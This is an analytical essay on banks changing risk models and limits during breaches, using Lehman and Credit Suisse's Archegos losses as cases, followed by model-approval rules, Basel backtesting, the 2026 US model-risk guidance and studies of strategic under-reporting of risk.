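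The two annual limits showed an increase of 21%, but measured by a consistent method, the $4 billion limit was 63% too high. The change of method hid most of the increase, although raising a limit is usually easier to notice than changing a model. The new limit was also close to the risk Lehman was already taking. In October 2007 the limit was at least $3.3 billion and measured risk was more than 20% above it, so measured risk must have been about $4 billion or more.

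The drafts of the 2007 limit suggest that staff may have been working towards a preferred answer. In November 2006 they calculated that the limit could be as high as $3.9 billion, but recommended $3.3 billion because markets were unusually calm. Two days later they used a different method and recommended $3.2 billion. Drafts in January gave $3.8 billion and $3.0 billion. The final calculation gave $3.3 billion again, this time without any reduction for calm markets. Another version, which held pay to 55% of revenue, gave a much lower limit, and someone stamped those calculations "unacceptable result". Agreement between several methods is normally reassuring, but less so if people can keep adjusting the methods until the results match.

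### The assets missing from the stress tests

Lehman also ran stress tests, which estimate the loss from a particular crisis, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. It left positions that it did not trade, including commercial real estate, out of these tests, and the SEC knew this. Every test that Lehman shared with the SEC showed a loss of less than $4 billion. When staff experimented with adding the missing assets in 2008, one test showed a loss of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion, so most of the potential loss came from assets that Lehman left out of the official tests.

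These results qualify the examiner's praise for the risk models. The risk appetite figures gave a warning, but the stress tests would have reassured directors who looked at them. Valukas called the tests meaningless at best and misleading at worst. Lehman also had no limit on stress losses, so even a result of $13.4 billion would not have been a breach.

### Why nobody enforced the limit

Antoncic reported to an executive who also ran a business line, although SEC rules required an independent risk function. She told Valukas that she had opposed the large increase in the 2007 limit, and that Lehman then left her out of some risk decisions, including the one on Archstone. The chief executive and the president denied marginalizing her. In September 2007 Lehman announced that its chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, would replace her. He had no background in risk management, and the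 finance department calculated the limit. Lehman's directors and the SEC were confident that he could do the job.

Antoncic also said that in 2007 the president cut the papers for the firm's risk committee to a single page. That page showed how much risk the firm was taking but not the limit.

The SEC received monthly figures for both. When it learned of the October breach, it asked only whether staff had reported the breach to the right people within Lehman. Its officials said they did not think it was their role to replace management's business judgement with their own. Valukas thought the SEC had the authority to intervene and should have used it.

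He nevertheless found "no colorable claims" arising from the decisions to exceed the limits, meaning no claims with enough support to justify bringing them to court. Managers had expected the deals to make money, and the law broadly protects business decisions that turn out badly. Lehman's 2007 annual report dropped a passage about risk appetite that earlier filings had included, but he found no basis for a claim that the omission was misleading, because Lehman had never told investors that it had risk appetite limits. A firm could therefore call a limit binding, breach it for months and raise it without giving the bankruptcy estate grounds to sue its managers.

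### Credit Suisse's doubts about its own figures

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, defaulted. A committee of the bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the bank published the result as *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

Archegos bet on share prices through swaps with Credit Suisse. If a share rose, the bank paid Archegos the gain, and if it fell, Archegos paid the bank. The bank bought the shares as a hedge, so its main risk was that Archegos would default when prices were falling. It held collateral, called margin, against that risk. In 2019 it cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps to 7.5% of their value, from an average of 20%. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) explains that this margin was also static, so Archegos's leverage could change over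 time. When the shares rose, the same dollar amount of margin covered a larger position.

The bank's main measure of this risk was potential exposure, the most it could lose, at a 95% confidence level, if the client defaulted. The limit for Archegos was $20 million. Potential exposure reached $203 million on April 10, 2020, and $528 million on August 24, more than 26 times the limit.

Staff had some reason to doubt these figures. In January 2020 the bank had retired its old model, which simulated losses from past price movements. The replacement was not ready for equity swaps until December, so in the meantime the bank used a simpler model that it expected to give higher figures. The simpler model did give higher figures for many clients, but some of the big increases turned out to come from data or calculation errors. Both the trading business's own risk unit and the independent credit risk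 team began to give less weight to potential exposure.

But the new method alone cannot explain the breach. On March 20, two months after the change, Archegos's potential exposure was zero. Three weeks later it was ten times the limit under the same method. March 20 ended the only week from February 2020 onwards in which Archegos wasn't betting, on balance, that shares would rise. The simpler model may have exaggerated the breach, but it seems to have detected a real change in the portfolio.

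The staff's doubts would have justified checking the Archegos figure quickly and barring new purchases until the check was done. Instead, the breach remained for 169 days on the bank's list of problems to fix.

### A milder scenario and higher limits

Archegos was also far above its limit on scenario exposure, a measure that did not depend on the disputed model. Scenario exposure is the loss the bank would suffer in a specified market crash after using the client's margin. Credit Suisse normally assumed a crash in which shares fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in Japan and emerging markets. On July 22, 2020, Archegos's scenario exposure was $828 million, against a limit of $250 million.

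At the end of August the head of the business's risk unit asked the credit risk team to use a milder scenario, called Bad Week, with falls of 20% and 30%. Before taking the post, he had handled the bank's sales relationship with Archegos and had never worked in risk. He argued that a shorter period of stress made sense because Archegos held widely traded shares and the bank could end the swaps on any day. He also said the change would help resolve the breach. The credit risk team agreed.

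The limit stayed at $250 million, although the bank's official limits were based on the severe scenarios. The milder scenario therefore loosened the limit in practice. It cut the assumed price falls by a third, but could reduce the measured exposure by more. For example, if a client would lose $1.5 billion in the severe scenario and has posted $700 million in margin, the bank's exposure is $800 million. If the loss is a third smaller, the exposure falls to $300 million, a drop of more than 60%. The effect was smaller for Archegos, where exposure went from above $800 million in August to nearly $500 million under the new scenario on September 1, still almost twice the limit.

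The case for the milder scenario would have been reasonable for a client with modest holdings, but four of Archegos's positions were each equal to two to four days of all trading in the stock. By January 2021 Archegos itself estimated that selling its whole portfolio would take two weeks to a month. The bank kept using the milder scenario until late February.

The credit risk team also raised the limits in early 2021. It lowered Archegos's credit rating from BB- to B+ and, in the same review, recommended raising the potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million for funds with the lower rating, so the increase needed an exception, which the investment bank's chief risk officer approved. The team also doubled the scenario limit to $500 million.

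In February the team proposed asking Archegos for another $1 billion of margin. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually agreed to provide $500 million, mostly by converting spare margin the bank already held. Between March 11 and March 19 the bank returned $2.4 billion of other margin at Archegos's request. Archegos defaulted on March 26.

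The measures that staff had discounted or softened were too low. The final loss was about ten times the potential exposure of August 2020 and six times the scenario exposure at the end of that month. Part of the difference arose because Archegos's positions with the bank had more than doubled by March. But the scenarios also assumed that all shares in a market would fall together, so Archegos's bets against whole stock indices appeared to offset its few very large holdings. When those shares fell sharply, the index bets gave little protection. Staff were right that the bank's risk figures were unreliable, but they had mostly looked for reasons the figures might be too high.

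Credit Suisse's investigators found no fraud or ill intent, and concluded that the bank's systems had identified the risk but its people failed to act. The bank commissioned the investigation, so what the report leaves out also matters. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, an article from the news service Risk.net, points out that the report does not discuss US rules requiring a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports. Those reviews might have alerted more senior people to the breaches.

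### The breaches that nobody investigated

If property prices had recovered in 2008, nobody would have recalculated Lehman's risk appetite limit, and its managers might have remembered raising it as good judgement. Investigators study disasters, so their reports cannot show how often an organization changes a model or limit during a breach and nothing goes wrong.

Credit Suisse's report gives one indication of how common long breaches are. In October 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported 1,004 open breaches of limits on what clients and trading partners might owe it. New trades or movements of collateral had caused 180 of them, which had been open for an average of 47 days. Market movements had caused the other 824, which had been open for an average of 100 days. The great majority evidently did not lead to a loss like the one from Archegos. Archegos's 169 days on the list would not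 have stood out much at the time, though they look damning in hindsight. The auditors did not count changes of model or limit, so we can't tell from their figures how many of those changes were harmless.

Studying only failures can make escapes seem more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 firms change a risk model during a breach. In 900 cases the change is a justified correction, and in 100 it is an escape. If 1% of the corrections and 10% of the escapes are followed by a disaster, and investigators examine only the disasters, they will see 9 corrections and 10 escapes. More than half of the changes they examine will be escapes, although only one in ten of all the changes was.

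The same problem affects the warning signs that investigators find. Lehman replaced a cautious chief risk officer, and Credit Suisse put a salesman in charge of a risk unit. Firms that survived may have made similar appointments just as often, so these two cases are not enough to establish that the appointments contributed to the failures. To find out, someone would have to record model changes and the circumstances around them as they happen, before anyone knows which firms will fail.

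## Bank rules on who may change a risk model

Bank supervisors already collect a record of this kind for some models. A bank needs a supervisor's permission to calculate its required capital with its own model, and must then report changes to the model whether or not anything has gone wrong. The rules are much weaker for models that banks use only to check their own limits, and in the United States they became weaker still in April 2026.

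### From application to permission

By default, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (RWA) with a standardized approach, in which regulators set the weights. If regulators approve its internal model, the bank can replace some of those weights with its own estimates, which usually lowers its capital requirement. The saving helps pay for building the model, but it also gives the bank a reason to prefer low estimates. Statistical studies suggest that some banks do underestimate risk for this reason.

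The process differs between countries but has the same main steps. The bank builds the model and runs it alongside its existing method for a while. Validators who did not build the model test it and write a report. The bank then applies to the supervisor for permission, submitting the documentation, the validation report, the test results and an estimate of the effect on its capital. The supervisor's staff often spend weeks at the bank reviewing data and code and interviewing the people who run the model. The supervisor can refuse permission, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as extra capital until the bank fixes a weakness.

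A permission covers only the portfolios named in it, and the newest international standards narrow its scope further. In the UK, for example, the PRA proposed to grant permission for individual trading desks, so it could withdraw permission from one desk without affecting the others.

### Changes after approval

The rules sort changes by size, because a bank that had to apply again every time it corrected a price feed would soon stop making corrections. The EU did this for credit-risk models in 2014 and for market-risk models in 2015. The table lists the main EU thresholds and the matching US rule for market risk.

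| Rule | When the supervisor must agree first | When the bank only has to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU, market-risk models | Listed major changes, or any change that moves the model's risk figure by 10% or the bank's modelled market-risk capital by 5% | Two weeks ahead for some listed changes; afterwards, at least once a year, for the rest |
| EU, credit-risk models | Listed major changes, or any change that cuts RWA by 1.5% across the bank's credit risk or by 15% for the loans the model covers | Two months ahead for medium-sized changes; afterwards for the rest |
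| US, market-risk models | First use of a model | Promptly, for a new product or business line, a material change in a portfolio's RWA, or a material change in assumptions |

EU banks may not split a large change into several small ones, and when in doubt about a change's class, they must choose the stricter one. The EU's newer law on market-risk models still separates changes that need permission from those that need only notice.

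JPMorgan's 2012 model change halved a VaR figure. That reduction was five times the EU's 10% threshold, so an EU bank could not have used such a change for capital until its supervisor agreed. A US bank can start using the new figure as soon as it has told its supervisor, who may later rescind the approval if the model no longer reflects the risks. Both rules work only if banks seek approval and notify supervisors when required. The OCC found that JPMorgan had skipped a required approval and was using 40 VaR models that its own validators had rejected, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, a letter from Senator Carl Levin to US regulators.

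Another weakness of the thresholds is that they measure a change's effect only on the bank's current portfolio. A small effect can grow large once traders learn which positions get lower risk figures under the new model. At JPMorgan, the gap between the two models widened after the switch.

### One figure for capital, another for limits

These approval rules don't cover a model that a bank uses only for its own limits. JPMorgan calculated VaR at 99% confidence for its regulators and at 95% for its limits and its investors. Levin could find no public policy reason for the difference, and he asked regulators to consider whether to keep allowing it. He also wanted them to promote standardized models and give banks less discretion over their own.

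Banks have decent reasons for having two figures. The traditional capital calculation covers ten days, because a bank may need that long to get out of its positions, while a trading desk wants to know its risk for the next day. Approval is also slow, and if every model behind a limit needed it, banks would spend months managing risk with figures they knew to be wrong.

Both the EU and the US require a bank to build its capital model into its daily risk management, which makes it harder to keep one model for regulators and another for the bank's own decisions. But they don't require the bank to set its limits with the capital model, so during a breach it can change the limit model on its own authority. The capital figure can still serve as a check. If a new model halves the VaR on a desk's limit report while the approved capital model shows no change, somebody should explain the difference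 before the desk starts buying again.

### The Basel backtest

Once a capital model is in use, its main continuing test is a count of exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger than VaR. The Basel Committee set up the test in 1996. The bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with the day's profit or loss for each of the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

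The test uses one-day figures even though the traditional capital calculation uses ten-day ones. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reasoned that a trading bank's portfolio changes so much in ten days that a ten-day result would be a poor check on the model. A busy desk's positions can change a lot even in one day, so banks also calculate a hypothetical result, which assumes they held the previous evening's positions all day.

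The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone, and the zone determines a multiplier in the capital formula. The current multipliers come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the Basel standards and now calls the yellow zone amber. The last column gives the chance that a perfectly accurate model would have at least that many exceptions, if exceptions are independent.

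| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Old multiplier | Current multiplier | Chance of at least this many with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.02% |

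Current multipliers are half the old ones, but capital has not halved because the new formula multiplies expected shortfall instead of VaR. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, measured for a period of market stress.

About one accurate model in nine will land outside the green zone in a given year, so supervisors do not conclude from a yellow result alone that the model is wrong. They raise the bank's capital requirement, but the bank can argue its case. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is faulty and tell the bank to start repairing it.

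The multipliers follow from the normal distribution. Five exceptions in 250 days is 2% of days, so the bank's supposed 99% VaR is behaving like a 98% VaR. The 99% threshold lies 2.326 standard deviations from the mean and the 98% threshold lies 2.054, so:

3 × (2.326 ÷ 2.054) ≈ 3.40

The multiplier raises capital by about the same proportion as the number of exceptions implies VaR should rise. Ten exceptions imply a rise of about a third (2.326 ÷ 1.751 ≈ 1.33), which gives the multiplier of 4.00 at the bottom of the scale.

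The scale stops there, so it cannot fully offset a change as large as JPMorgan's. If losses follow the normal distribution, a 99% VaR at half its true size lies 1.163 standard deviations from the mean. Losses exceed it on 12.2% of days, which is 30.6 exceptions a year instead of 2.5. The old multiplier would have to rise from 3 to 6 to undo the error, but it rises only to 4. Under the old formula, a bank with a true VaR of $100 million needs $300 million of capital. If it halves the VaR and goes straight into the red zone, it needs $200 million, a third less, even with the maximum penalty.

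So the multiplier deters small understatements better than large ones. The deterrent to large ones is that a supervisor may order repairs or withdraw the permission. Either action would normally come within months, because halving a 99% VaR leads to an exception about every eight trading days, or ten in about four months.

The backtest is much worse at showing that a model is too strict. An accurate 99% VaR has an 8% chance of producing no exceptions in a year, so a year without exceptions is very weak evidence for lowering it. The same result would be strong evidence at 95%, where the expected number of exceptions is 12.5.

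### How long to run the old and new models together

These counts also help a bank decide how long to calculate the old and new VaR side by side before relying on the new one. A disagreement between the two models shows up quickly, but learning which is right takes longer because it depends on losses that haven't happened yet.

For market-risk models, EU rules have required banks to measure the effect of a change over a period of up to 15 business days. That is long enough to classify the change but too short to show whether the changed model is accurate. Over 15 days, an accurate 99% VaR has a 14% chance of at least one exception, and a VaR half that size has a 14% chance of none.

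A model that gives half the true 95% VaR produces about 51 exceptions a year instead of 12.5. The next table shows how well an alarm triggered by a set number of exceptions distinguishes that model from an accurate one.

| VaR | Length of run | Exceptions that set off the alarm | False alarm with an accurate model | Alarm with a halved VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 trading days | 2 | 4% | 90% |
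| 99% | 60 trading days | 3 | 2% | 98% |
| 95% | 30 trading days | 4 | 6% | 89% |
| 95% | 60 trading days | 7 | 3% | 98% |

Sixty trading days, or about three months, is therefore long enough to catch an error of this size. At JPMorgan, a run of that length starting on January 27, 2012, would have lasted until late April, a month after the traders stopped buying. If the bank had kept using the old VaR for the limit during that run, the unit would have been in breach throughout.

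Smaller errors take far longer to find. A 95% VaR that is 20% too low produces about 24 exceptions a year instead of 12.5, and a bank would need around 275 trading days to have a 90% chance of detecting the error while keeping false alarms to 5%. No bank will leave a disputed breach open for over a year, so banks have to settle small changes mainly by examining the reasoning and the data.

All these figures assume normal losses and independent exceptions. Real exceptions cluster, so three quiet months may prove nothing. A bank can save time by running the new model on past years, including a crisis, if it has the data and nobody tuned the model on those years. The Federal Reserve and the OCC, in their joint *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), recommended testing both the original and the adjusted model against actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, they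 advised, it probably needed more work before replacing the original.

### The exceptions of March 2020

At the start of the coronavirus pandemic, markets moved so violently that many banks recorded several exceptions within weeks. Most models estimate VaR from recent history, which had been calm. The exceptions raised the multipliers, as the backtest's designers intended, while VaR itself was climbing. Banks' required capital therefore rose sharply just when supervisors wanted them to keep trading with customers.

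European supervisors publicly changed how they treated the breaches. At the end of March the UK's PRA let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing the capital they held for risks that their VaR models left out. In April the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, lowered another part of the multiplier that it controls and promised to review the decision after six months. In June the EU changed the law so that supervisors could let a bank disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in its model.

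This changed the test during a breach and lowered the capital requirement, but it differed in most important ways from the changes at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse. People outside the banks made the decision and published it. Each bank's VaR stayed the same, and banks kept counting exceptions, so anyone could still see how badly the models had done. The relief also had a time limit or a review date.

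The condition about deficiencies was the weak point, because a model that cannot reflect a crisis until one appears in its data arguably has a deficiency, and nearly every bank had such a model. The Basel Committee had foreseen in its original framework that a sudden change in how markets behave could cause exceptions at many banks at once. It wanted banks to update their models for the change as quickly as they could within their normal procedures. That is sensible when the update raises VaR, as it generally would have in March 2020. Supervisors said openly that their main reason for granting relief was the effect on the economy rather than confidence in the models. A bank's managers would find it hard to admit that they had changed a model mainly to protect their own trading profits.

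### Tests of the machinery, and a floor under the result

The backtest checks only the final figure. Reforms that the Basel Committee completed in 2019 add a test of the calculations behind it, called profit-and-loss attribution. A trading desk values its positions with its own detailed pricing systems, while the risk model often uses simpler formulas and fewer market prices. The test compares the daily profits and losses that each would have produced from the same positions over 250 days. It measures how similarly the two series rank the days from best to worst, and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which give the share of days with results below any given amount.

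A desk fails, and has to use the standardized approach, if the rank correlation is below 0.70 or the largest gap is above 0.12. If a risk model recorded every price movement at half its real size, it would still rank the days perfectly. The correlation would be 1, so that measure alone would miss the error. But if profits and losses are normally distributed, the largest gap would be about 0.16, and the desk would fail.

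According to BIS, each desk must pass both this test and its own backtest, and banks must repeat the tests every quarter. The desk backtest allows up to 12 exceptions a year at 99%, which is lenient for a single desk but still far below the 30.6 exceptions from a halved VaR. Testing desks separately also prevents a bank from using good results at other desks to hide a bad one.

Banks complained that the attribution test could reject sound models. Panayiotis Dionysopoulos of ISDA, the derivatives industry association, made the same criticism to Markets Media, calling the test sensible in principle but complex to apply. The complaint is strongest for well-hedged desks, whose gains and losses nearly cancel out. What is left may consist largely of small pricing differences, so the two profit-and-loss series that the test compares can look unrelated even though the desk is taking little risk.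 A risk model can also pass the test by perfectly matching desk valuations that are stale or overly optimistic.

The output floor limits the benefit of internal models without testing them. When it fully applies, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standardized approaches would give. If the standardized approaches give $1,000 billion, the bank must use at least $725 billion, even if its own models produce a lower figure.

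The floor applies to the whole bank's total, so a change in one portfolio can easily leave the total above it. Suppose this bank's models give $800 billion in total, with $40 billion from one trading unit. If the unit halves its figure, the total falls to $780 billion, still well above the floor, and the bank keeps the entire saving. The floor would stop a bank from lowering all its figures slightly, but it would not have stopped a change like JPMorgan's. It also doesn't apply to internal limits.

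### What the European review found

From 2016 to 2021 the ECB reviewed models that banks already had permission to use. Its staff carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The ECB estimated that the resulting decisions increased the banks' RWA by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models concerned.

If the errors had been accidental and reviewers had been equally alert to understated and overstated risk, corrections in the two directions should have roughly cancelled out, but they didn't. Some of the increase came from a change of standards, because national supervisors had read the same EU law differently and the ECB settled on one reading. Reviewers may also look harder for understated risk, whereas a trading desk looks harder for overstated risk. But an increase of this size makes it hard to conclude that approval keeps a model accurate.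 Data become outdated, portfolios change, and the minor changes that banks only have to report can add up.

The newer safeguards have arrived unevenly.

| Place | Output floor in 2026 | New market-risk rules, including the attribution test |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025, at 55% in 2026 and rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Postponed to January 2027 |
| UK | Due in January 2027 at 60%, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Due in January 2027, but in January 2028 for internal models |
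| US | Not in force | Not in force; the agencies decided to rework their 2023 proposal |

The US does have an older floor. Its largest banks calculate their capital ratios with and without internal models for credit risk, and the lower ratio counts. But both calculations use the bank's VaR for market risk, so this floor gives little protection against a change in a trading model.

### US guidance before and after April 2026

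For models outside the capital rules, including those behind internal limits, US supervisors rely on guidance. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the first full version, SR 11-7, in April 2011. The guidance had been in place for nine months when JPMorgan replaced its VaR model. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

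| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the outcome | Rigor matters more than organizational structure |
| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data | Also possible for "an urgent business need" |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
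| Criticism from the model's users | Useful, but likely to be one-sided | Useful |
| Spreadsheets built by users | "Particularly prone to model risk" | Simple spreadsheet arithmetic is not a model |
| Departing from the guidance | Falls short of "supervisory expectations" | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Both versions of the guidance rely on effective challenge, which the agencies said in 2011 depends on incentives, competence and influence. They suggested, for instance, that banks tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the new one cuts the long discussion of independence to a brief statement.

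The 2011 text warned directly about changes made under pressure. The agencies wrote that managers hurt by a model's results may usefully question it, but are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". They therefore told banks to examine the motives behind such criticism and to seek criticism from outside the business line. In the new version, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still encourage managers to raise questions, particularly about unexpected results, but they have dropped the warning. They do mention conflicts of interest between those who develop models and those who validate them, but that is a different problem from a desk finding only the errors that count against it.

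The exception for "urgent business need" is broader than the one in the 2011 guidance. That guidance let a bank use an unvalidated model if something prevented validation, such as missing data, provided the bank documented this, told senior management and added other controls. Now the bank's own urgency can be enough, again with controls. The agencies did not say whose need counts or who decides that it is urgent, so a bank that wants to close this loophole would have to bar the unit subject to the limit from invoking the exception.

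A good argument supports the new text on structure. JPMorgan's separate validation unit still approved the flawed model, and the 2011 guidance also accepted that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". But an outsider can check who reports to whom before a model goes into use. Rigor is much harder for an outsider to see, and people usually discover that it was missing after the losses.

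### The agencies' reasons, and the objections

The agencies attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling. They mainly emphasized proportion. They want each bank to focus on the models that matter most to its business, and expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners and banks had been applying the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC recalled that it had already told community banks they did not need to validate every model annually.

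This complaint is fair for a small bank with a simple credit-scoring formula, but it's a less convincing reason to relax the text that applies to the largest banks' trading desks. A $30 billion threshold could have helped small banks without changing the text for those desks.

The promise not to criticize is also qualified. The FDIC wrote in its summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), that non-compliance "alone" would not lead to criticism. Under a footnote to the joint text, supervisors may still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. An examiner who thinks a bank changed its VaR model to escape a limit can therefore still object, but must now argue that the change was unsafe, rather than only show that nobody independent had checked it.

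Critics worry most about the effect inside banks. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable desk's new model could once cite examiners' expectations. Compliance Podcast Network's *Banking Regulators Cut Model Risk Guidance* describes reduced leverage for staff who push for careful controls and a smaller role for internal audit. Its hosts also complain that the OCC's guidance shrank from 109 pages to 12. That comparison overstates the cut to the joint guidance, because the 2011 text was only about 21 pages long. The concern about leverage is more serious, because effective challenge needs people with the standing to insist, and many validators got much of that standing from the regulator.

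### AI models outside the guidance

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, code or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should govern them through their general risk controls. The American Bankers Association had asked for clarity. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), the association's president, Rob Nichols, said applying the old guidance to AI had created uncertainty and held back innovation.

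*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the old framework fitted large language models badly but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI systems, whatever the guidance covers. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that by June, routine examinations had begun to include questions about banks' use of AI.

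In November the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. It covers AI used in risk management, lending and payments. It suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation and tighter limits on what a system can do by itself. This could apply to a bank that lets an AI agent recalibrate its VaR model. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards, and that banks may adjust how independent their checks are to suit each use.

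The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator argued that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed as AI-related risks grow.

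## Statistical studies of banks that measure their own risk

The ECB's review suggests that banks' own models tend to understate risk, but not that they do so because banks benefit from low figures. To test that, economists compare the risk figures banks produce when a low figure would benefit them a lot with those they produce when it would benefit them little. Honest errors should be about the same in both cases. Several studies, using quite different data, found lower figures where banks had more to gain from them. Others found that banks' VaR was much too high.

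### Exceptions at banks short of capital

For *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations of 99% VaR from 2002 to 2013. They checked whether banks that began a quarter with little equity had more exceptions that quarter.

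A bank short of capital might trade less or gamble, and its VaR would then fall or rise because its actual risk had changed. Counting exceptions avoids this problem because an accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky the portfolio is.

The researchers compared each bank with its own average and controlled for factors that affected all banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank understates its VaR by about 20% and lowers its capital requirement for market risk by a fifth. The effect was almost twice as large when the bank's share price had just fallen by 5% or more, since such a fall makes it harder to raise money by selling new shares.

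The main alternative explanation is that some banks' models were slow to reflect the 2008 crisis. Such a bank would have had many exceptions, and its losses would have reduced its equity, so exceptions and low equity would occur together even if no bank wanted to report a low risk figure. Begley and colleagues still found the result when they left out 2007, the year the models had had the least time to adjust, and when they controlled for a bank's earlier exceptions.

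The researchers also used the Basel zones to test the effect of incentives. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year in the green zone, so it has a reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight expects to end up in the yellow zone anyway and has less to lose from another exception. The first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and the second averaged 2.38. The quality of banks' models presumably doesn't change abruptly between three past exceptions and four, so the researchers attribute the jump to incentives.

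This test is weaker than it looks, because only 24 observations fall in the yellow group and a bank with seven recent exceptions probably does have a worse model than a bank with none. Narrowing the comparison to banks with two to seven past exceptions left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.50 against 2.48, and the researchers found no such jump when they moved the threshold elsewhere. Both results ease the second concern, but the narrower comparison relies on even fewer observations.

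A bigger problem is that the main result depends on data from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the effect of equity was indistinguishable from zero in their stricter comparisons. They conclude that banks understate risk most when capital is scarce everywhere. But weaker banks may also have had models that performed worse in the crisis.

*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) points out that there is little other empirical work on this question for trading risk. The most useful addition is *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, which examines how a bank might get a lower risk figure. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova gathered data on the choices inside banks' VaR models, including the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history. Reported risk differed systematically with each of these choices, and banks with little equity tended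 to choose less conservative methods. Sizova also found evidence of under-reporting in a larger set of VaR data than the one Begley and colleagues used.

### One borrower under two sets of rules

Loans allow a cleaner test because several banks often lend to the same company and have to estimate the same risk. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans, which recorded each bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year.

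From 2007 Germany let banks use their own estimates of default probability to calculate the capital they needed for a loan. Under the standardized approach, these estimates did not affect capital. The 45 banks that chose the model-based approach had to switch one portfolio at a time, over as much as five years, as supervisors approved the model for each. In the meantime, each bank estimated default probabilities for all its loans, but only some of the estimates affected its capital.

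From 2008 to 2012, the banks' average estimate of the probability of default was 1.8% for loans under the model-based approach and 2.6% for their other loans. Yet the model-based loans defaulted more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. This alone doesn't show that the rules caused the difference, because the two groups contained different borrowers and some banks had moved more of their loans to the model-based approach than others.

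An example with made-up numbers shows how the researchers dealt with this. Firm X has a 1% chance of default and firm Y a 2% chance, and both borrow from banks A and B. Bank A is optimistic, so its estimates are always 10% too low, while bank B's are normally right. Both banks also cut an estimate by 25% when it affects their capital.

| Borrower | Bank A's estimate | Bank B's estimate | Estimate that affects capital, compared with the other |
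|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X | 0.675% (affects capital) | 1.0% (does not) | 32.5% lower |
| Firm Y | 1.8% (does not) | 1.5% (affects capital) | 16.7% lower |

Comparing two estimates for the same firm in the same year removes the firm's own riskiness. A recession or a bad manager makes firm X more likely to default, but it does so for both banks. (German loan contracts usually provide that a default on one loan counts as a default on all of them, so the banks really are estimating the same event.) The comparison for firm X still mixes the effect of the rules with bank A's optimism and comes out too large. For firm Y the optimism works in the other direction and the result is too small. Combining the two rows cancels it:

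√(0.675 × 0.833) = 0.75

This recovers the 25% cut, although the researcher never knew either firm's true risk or how optimistic bank A was. With thousands of firms, a regression does the same job:

log(estimate) = firm effect for that year + bank effect for that year + δ × (1 if the estimate affects capital, otherwise 0) + loan characteristics + error

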